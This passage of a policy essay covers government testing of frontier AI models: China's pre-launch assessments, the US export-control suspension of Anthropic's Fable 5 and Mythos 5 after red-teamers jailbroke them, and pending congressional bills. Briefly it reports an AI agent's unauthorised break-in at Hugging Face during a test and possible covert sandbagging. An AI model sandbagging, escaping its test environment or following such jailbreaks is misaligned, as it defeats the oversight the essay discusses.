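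If a developer declines to take part, a government can do little except apply pressure. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly called on Meta in June 2026 to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had done. By August Meta was taking part in the framework, and in September it signed the accord. The pressure may have persuaded Meta, though the order of events does not prove that. Canada has had less success. An expert there told Schwab and colleagues that its voluntary code carries little weight because major frontier developers have not signed it. The White House can offer contracts and threaten restrictions, but most governments have much less to bargain with.

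A developer can also take part but give the testers less than they need, by sending the model late or withholding the version without safeguards. This is harder to notice than a refusal, because the company can still truthfully announce that the government tested its model. An evaluator that publishes its methods can reveal this by stating how many days it had and which version it received, but under the American framework the public might never learn either fact.

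## Governments that can approve or halt a release: China, US export controls and the bills before Congress

China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they open a generative AI service to the public. The United States has no such requirement, but in June 2026 it used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their launch. Members of Congress have since proposed giving the government explicit power to block a model.

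### China's assessment before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its first comprehensive rules for public generative AI services in August 2023. Under Article 17 of these Interim Measures, providers whose models could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register the model with regulators and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A general-purpose chatbot would almost certainly be covered, because its users can ask it about politics. A model used only within a company probably would not be, because the rules apply to services for the public.

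To pass, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. The assessment is therefore political censorship as well as a safety check.

A national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into specific criteria for the assessment. It covers 31 categories of risk, grouped under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. It also sets requirements for collecting training data and monitoring a model after launch. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the assessment is compulsory, so a provider that ignored the standard would presumably have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

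The standard includes numerical thresholds, which most tests of frontier risks lack. A pass mark is easier to set for content because a tester can ask a chatbot a fixed list of questions and count the unacceptable answers. The same method would be a poor guide to the danger from weapons, because a chatbot that answered 99% of questions acceptably might still give an attacker the instructions he needed.

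### Weapons and loss of control in China's rules

Chinese authorities have acknowledged the more extreme risks, but mostly in documents that do not bind companies. The AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team updated in September 2025, lists the risks of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons and of loss of human control. The same committee's emergency guidelines sort AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

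The Cybersecurity Law is binding, and an October 2025 update added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's AI safety rules still mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks, as California does.

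Voluntary efforts go further. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models before release and to red-team them throughout their life cycle. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines", which call for stronger protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing a model. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents.

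Little about the resulting tests is public. DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but did not publish the results. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported in November 2025 on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. It rated two of them high-risk, and one of its concerns was how often non-professionals could use a model to produce complete attack code.

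Support for earlier and stricter testing has grown among Chinese experts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. The World Internet Conference published the report in November 2026. Contributors came from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but the report does not represent any government's position.

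China could make such tests compulsory without creating a new approval process, because companies already have to pass an assessment before launch. Regulators could extend that assessment to cover weapons and cyberattacks, but they would still need people who could draw out a model's abilities, which takes different skills from judging its answers.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic built Fable for the general public and set it to pass requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company offered Mythos only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

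The US government had helped test Fable before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, posted that day that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks with several steps. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

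A report from Amazon caused more alarm in Washington. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House asked Dario Amodei to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

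The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

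The department loosened the order on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). He allowed the company to release Mythos to "certain trusted partners" but did not change the restrictions on Fable. Benno Kass, a department spokesman, said the department had worked to keep America the leader in AI "while safeguarding our security".

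Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable was back online the next day. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

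### Whether the evidence justified the order

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department had shut down a model whose old safeguards its own experts rated highly. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic had an interest in presenting it favourably.

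Anthropic also tried to reproduce Amazon's findings on other models. Several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, although nobody outside Anthropic appears to have confirmed the results.

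UK AISI's work gives more reason for concern. A jailbreak that sometimes worked over several steps could have become much more useful to an attacker with further effort. The Commerce Department's public statements did not set out the technical case for the order, so the public cannot tell whether this risk influenced the department or whether officials had a better reason than the one Anthropic describes.

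### How export law produced a recall

Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive technology. Officials do not have to show that a product is unsafe for its users, so they could act against a model without a law on testing. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the order as an "is-informed letter", in which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports.

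Such an order can also apply inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that giving a foreign national in the country access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". The law firm calls the Anthropic order the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic served customers around the world and could not tell which of its users in the United States were foreign nationals, so the export ban had the effect of a recall.

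This makes export law an unreliable safety tool. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a French hospital would have lost access. Restricting foreign users also would not stop a model from causing damage on its own during a test, as happened at Hugging Face a month later.

The process had three weaknesses that a statute could address. No published criteria said how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule against any successful jailbreak could have stopped every new release. After the dispute, it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

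- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone can find or obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these. A government could use such a scale to explain why it acted on one jailbreak and not another, but the companies that wrote the scale would have an interest in setting a high threshold for action.

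Anthropic also had no formal notice or chance to fix the problem. The order took effect immediately, although according to Sacks the White House had warned Amodei informally. The company got the restrictions lifted through negotiation rather than a hearing. Its executives met Lutnick and other officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once they were satisfied but did not publish their criteria.

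Speed was the main advantage. Officials acted within three days of the launch, and the company improved its safeguards within three weeks. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, holding a month of hearings first would have given attackers that long to use the model.

The episode also gave later government requests more force. When the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, the company did so without waiting for an order. Sam Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

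In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The proposals in Washington

Of the two main bills in Congress, the American AI Security Act would have the government review a model before release, and the FRONTIER Act would let it halt a model at any stage in an emergency. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and Amodei set out broader principles on 30 November 2026.

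| Proposal | Trigger | Tester | Time limit | Standard for blocking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release or a substantial modification of a covered model | The NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk from development, release or internal use | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; the longer ones are renewable | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The Secretary of Commerce, with later court review |
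| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Amodei's principles | A model too powerful to contain easily | Outside evaluators inside the company | A temporary halt; separately, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps train others | The model is too powerful to contain easily | The US government |

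None of these is law. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, MeriTalk reported. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan.

The Democratic victories in November's midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. But bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the new majority could change them substantially if they are reintroduced.

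### Review before release or an emergency brake

The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do this work. His bill would require much of what Executive Order 14409 leaves voluntary.

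Thirty days is enough for many cyber tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took under a day. It is far too short for a laboratory trial with novices, so a review of biological risks would have to rely on other evidence. The review also would not cover incidents before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could reach such a case because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its release. An order could apply to certain users or uses, and by default it would also cover later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

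The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private organisation for continuing assessments. The organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

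The bill would give developers much of what Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order, and normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip the notice if the risk was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The decision would be due within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days. Renewing a final order would require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

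A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A dispute as short as the one over Fable could therefore end before any judge considered it.

The bill would make this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have prevented the June order, because the government could have argued that it was acting on a different ground, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreign intelligence services. A court would then have had to decide whether that was the real reason.

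Anthropic's best argument from June, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable, would also have been hard to use under the bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the other source is another foundation model. The government's harder task would have been to show that a few software flaws could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

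Anthropic's draft bill would make a halt harder to impose. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. The developer would get a neutral decision-maker from the start, but the judge might have only a few days to assess a technical dispute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

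Amodei's November principles are more restrictive in some respects. He would let the government halt the development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, a standard that includes no number of deaths or sum of money. That could let officials act before they could show that a disaster was imminent. It would also give them more discretion, which was part of Anthropic's complaint in June.

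### What happens if the reviewer misses the deadline

The American AI Security Act would allow a developer to release its model if the government did not finish the review in time. Under China's rules, a provider must pass an assessment before it can launch. US drug law uses both approaches. A company can generally begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, but it cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it.

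Allowing release by default protects developers from an agency that is slow or uses delay as an informal ban, but the public bears the risk if the agency is understaffed. If five developers each submitted a new or substantially modified model every two months, the NSA would receive 30 models a year. At 30 days each, it would have two or three under review at any time, or about five if every review needed the extension. If the NSA fell behind, models would be released before it had finished testing them.

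The developer could also gain by answering questions slowly or sending a version that was hard to test. Congress could prevent this by starting the review period only when the NSA had the model, documents and access it needed, and by pausing it while the agency waited for a reply.

Blocking by default gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate, but it also lets the agency delay a safe model indefinitely without having to justify a refusal. Such a delay would do the most harm when the model helps defenders find software flaws before attackers do.

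The FRONTIER Act has a different default because it does not require approval before release. If the Secretary misses a deadline, the order lapses and the developer can resume. That is reasonable for a power the government uses only in emergencies, but an agency that needed more than 45 days to understand a new danger might have to let the model back into use first.

A law could also allow a limited release by default if a review missed its deadline. The developer could then offer the model to vetted customers while the review continued. The Commerce Department did something similar on 26 June, when it let selected organisations use Mythos but kept Fable off the market.

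## Why some governments require tests and others do not

Dario Amodei wants Congress to require testing, although this would restrict Anthropic, the company he runs. The Trump administration prefers voluntary testing, partly because it fears that stricter rules would help China catch up. Some researchers who consider AI extremely dangerous also object to regulating it model by model, because they think the tests are too unreliable.

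### The case for requiring tests

A dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it. Vice President JD Vance warned the heads of the largest AI companies that models such as Claude Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to SarkariForms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Neither the developer nor its customers would bear most of the resulting losses, so they have too little reason to prevent them. Economists use the same argument to justify regulating pollution.

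In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He wants a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, which does not let manufacturers decide for themselves whether their aircraft are safe enough to fly.

Developers also know much more about their models than the public does. Amodei argued in June 2025 that companies might have less reason to disclose their safety work as their models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He was proposing a disclosure law, so his argument does not by itself justify requiring tests. But disclosure has limits, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could specify a risk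 report that a reluctant company could not easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy.

Testing before release matters most when nobody can undo the release. The Observer opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) points to drug law, which puts a barrier between experiments and widespread public use. The comparison is strongest for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable, though an attacker could do permanent damage before then.

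### Whether voluntary promises survive competition

Supporters of mandatory testing also argue that companies will abandon voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Their best example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

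On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a version without that commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported.

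Pausing AI development is a collective action problem. Suppose two developers would each prefer that both paused. If only one pauses, it loses customers and staff, and the risk barely falls because the other continues. Each will therefore continue unless it can rely on the other to stop. A law that binds both would solve the problem, but an American law would not bind a Chinese developer.

Companies did pause on their own later that year. Besides OpenAI's halts after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's pause of its riskier training environments, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

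These pauses show that competition does not always prevent caution. But they were short or limited to particular models, several followed embarrassing incidents, and each company could decide when to resume.

Anthropic's plans suggest that it would go further if its competitors had to do the same. InfoCom reports that the company will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company may have other reasons for starting with a short trial, but the gap is what one would expect if it feared falling behind.

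Critics doubt that Anthropic wants strict rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised Amodei's November essay but said the company should be judged on its actions. According to Common Dreams, he pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was a draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block models.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

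California came close to requiring tests in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required safety tests for powerful models before their public release, according to The Hill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's Attorney General and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The Attorney General could have held them liable if those models caused harm.

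State senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, argued that people were already trying to cause the harms it addressed. He told KQED the question was whether to let large models make it "even easier and smoother" to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and accepted that California might need its own rules. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would hold large systems to strict standards even for "the most basic functions".

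These objections support different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more models, but if the danger depends on how people use a model, it should regulate uses instead. thezvi replied that if companies were allowed to develop models unsafely, later restrictions on use could not be enforced on either users or the models themselves. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

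A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold. His objection to such thresholds therefore cannot fully explain the veto. It may have mattered more that SB 53 does not require tests.

Anthropic also thought it was too early for binding tests in 2023 and 2024. Amodei writes that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Anthropic supported disclosure laws first, partly to gather evidence for stricter ones. Amodei says Mythos has now supplied much of that evidence.

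### The case against requiring tests

**The tests are unreliable.** Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reported. They have good reason to worry about what a pass would mean, since OpenAI has admitted that it would probably miss covert sandbagging by Astra. A law could still require safeguards when a model does badly on the tests.

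Doubts about testing can also support stricter laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

**Delay could help China.** Vance told an international meeting in Paris in 2025 that countries would win the future of AI "by building", not by worrying about safety. In May 2026, David Sacks predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems rather than constrain American companies. But repairing those systems takes time, and delaying a new model's release can give defenders some of that time.

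Amodei thinks the United States can tolerate some delay if it keeps advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. This approach could make cooperation harder, since Observer reports that China already suspects American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up.

How much a rule would slow American developers depends on what it delays. If every release had to wait 30 days for a review, a company could keep training its next model during the review. Customers would get each model a month late, but the delay would not grow with each generation. Amodei has proposed a wait before developers use a model to improve its successors, and that delay could add up. If three generations each lost 60 days, the total would be six months, though developers could recover some of that by using older models in their research. Concern about China is therefore a stronger argument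 against limits on internal use than against a review before release.

**Large companies can absorb the cost more easily.** In an October 2025 post, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* quotes the post. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If testing cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

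A law can exempt smaller developers, and Anthropic's proposal applies to developers of the most capable models, according to The Decoder. But a start-up that grew past the threshold would face the whole cost at once. The lobbying over the federal order also showed that not all large companies want more testing.

**Officials may lack skill or abuse their power.** Amodei, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good economic decisions. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears open-ended orders could let officials control other aspects of AI, including "content-related matters".

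Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some support to the fear that a government with a veto over new models could use it to pressure a company in a dispute. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

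Amodei would limit the veto to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. But the danger of abuse would remain without a testing law, since the government used export law to stop Fable.

**Governments could punish harmful uses instead of requiring tests.** The June order, as published on the White House website, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This approach leaves legitimate users alone and relies on laws that courts already understand. It works poorly against a foreign intelligence service, and when AI agents act on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, there might be no human intruder to prosecute.

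Victims can also sue the developer. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with a testing law, but he thinks liability alone is not enough. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

### How Claude Mythos moved Washington towards testing

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump repealed a Biden order that required developers of the most capable models to share safety test results with the government. His administration then presented itself as an opponent of AI regulation. According to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration seeks safety review for new AI models* (Gökmen, 2026), officials had started work on a framework for reviewing models before the Mythos model appeared, but Mythos made the work urgent.

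Anthropic's Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, and the company at first refused to release it to the public. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. LatestLY's *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Bessent said afterwards that the model was "very powerful" and that some banks had better cybersecurity than others. Fortune (2026) reported that he led the government's response largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the global financial system.

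Bessent's concern helped bring in Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had rarely dealt with AI policy day to day. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes her as receptive to his warnings about banks. On 17 April, both met Amodei, even though the government was fighting his company in court over the Pentagon's designation.

About three weeks before the order's planned signing, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the review that officials were planning to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of drugs. The draft order was much weaker. Participation was voluntary, and the text expressly ruled out using it to create mandatory licensing (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). Developers could give the government up to 90 days' access before sharing a model with trusted partners. Some industry officials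 wanted 14 days, according to BGR, a lobbying firm.

Officials also disagreed about who should run the tests. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and officials who sided with industry. Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each spoke to Trump, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Görgen. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The calls may have changed his mind, but their timing does not prove it.

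Trump signed a revised order privately on 2 June, twelve days later. The table shows how little had changed.

| | Draft withdrawn on 21 May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners receive the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly not authorised | Expressly not authorised |
| Consultation with the Commerce Department | Through the director of NIST | Through the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST |

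Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. Sanders thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

Mythos led the administration, which had opposed most oversight, to invite companies to submit models for testing, but not to require them to. In July, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). On 29 September, Vance was still praising cooperation with companies over regulation (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

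### Why governments made different choices

A government that hosts frontier developers has more to lose if its rules slow them down or drive them away. Newsom noted early in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The EU hosts no frontier developer, so it puts less tax revenue and fewer jobs at risk, and its large market gives foreign companies a reason to comply. But this explains only part of the difference. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, and only the EU required developers to evaluate their models. China has leading developers of its own and still requires an assessment before launch, mainly to control what models say.

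Legal tradition also affects whether governments require tests. The EU has long required manufacturers to assess products such as toys and machinery against safety rules before selling them. The AI Act extends that approach to AI through technical standards. The United States requires approval for new drugs and aircraft, but it has mostly let software companies release products first and face liability for harm later. Japan may have less need for a statute, because companies there often treat ministry guidance as binding.

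Security agencies have their own reasons to want early access to advanced models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for US intelligence agencies not to have it. A classified review gives them that access without a public standard, which helps explain why the June order concentrates on cyber capabilities. Görgen objects that the FDA works under public rules and companies can challenge its decisions in court, while intelligence agencies keep their evaluations secret. But security agencies can also help with tests whose results are made public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped UK AISI design one, and the institute published the results.

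Public opinion has put pressure on American politicians. TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order* reported in May that graduates had booed speakers who promoted AI, voters were rebelling against data centres, and polls regularly showed negative attitudes towards AI. This pressure could help a testing law pass, but many voters worry about jobs and electricity bills, which testing models for cyberattack or weapons abilities would not address.

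### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could narrow several of these disputes. Researchers could check whether tests are valid by comparing pre-launch results with what users and attackers later got the model to do. Governments could record how many days each review delayed a launch, not counting delays the developer would have chosen anyway. Testers could estimate China's lag by running Chinese and American models on the same tasks with the same tools and budget. The six months in Sacks' prediction ended in November 2026, so testers could also check it by running Chinese models on UK AISI's cyber ranges.

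Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose a 30-day review reduced the chance of a catastrophic attack by one in a thousand. The review would prevent an average of $1 million in losses if the attack would cause $1 billion in damage, or $1 billion if it would cause $1 trillion. Some people would accept a review that cost far more than the losses it prevented on average, because they think a company has no right to impose even a small risk of mass death on people who never agreed to it. Others would give more weight to the patients, businesses and security teams who had to wait for a useful model.

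People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Amodei would block a model that did not meet high safety standards, while the Trump administration leaves the decision to the company unless officials find a reason to intervene. Evidence about past abuses could show how risky it is to give officials a veto, but people would still disagree about whether to trust a government or a company with that decision.

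Casar and Amodei both worry that AI could become too powerful for people to control. Casar would ban such systems. Amodei would slow their development instead, because he believes companies can build AI safely and fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build powerful AI first. Research might show which of them is right about safety, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept for the benefits of AI or to stay ahead of an authoritarian state.

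## How testing rules affect where developers work and release

Testing laws have the most influence over where AI companies sell their models, although opponents often warn that the companies will leave. A company can be based in one country, train its models in another and sell them in a third. It can also keep a model for its own staff.

| Decision | What a testing law can do | Other influences |
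|---|---|---|
| Where to base the company | Little, if the duty depends on where the company sells | Staff, investors, visas |
| Where to train | Little, for the same reason | Electricity, chips, local opposition to data centres |
| Where to release | Delay a launch or make a market less attractive | Market size, privacy and competition law, export controls |
| Whether to keep a model in-house | Make internal use more attractive, if only release triggers duties | Risk of misuse, the model's value for research |

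### Moving the laboratory does not remove the duty

The EU's duties depend on whether a company places a model on the EU market, not on where it trained the model. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the European Commission's examples of this, including offering a model through a programming interface, an app store or a website, and posting it for download. A developer that moved from Paris to Texas but kept selling in France would still have to test its model, and would also have to appoint an EU representative, as the AI Act requires of foreign developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act likewise covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and China's assessment applies to services offered to the public in China.

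A company can avoid these duties by withholding its product, but it then loses the customers. It can also withhold the product from only some customers. When Meta released Llama models that could process images in 2024, its licence excluded developers based in the EU but let Europeans use products that others had built with the models.

Export controls still apply to a technology after it leaves the country where it was developed. The American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's customers in Europe, and Anthropic could not have avoided it by leaving the European market. A developer's own government therefore gives it more reason to move than a foreign testing law does, although the same export controls could stop it from taking its models.

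### Threats to leave and what followed

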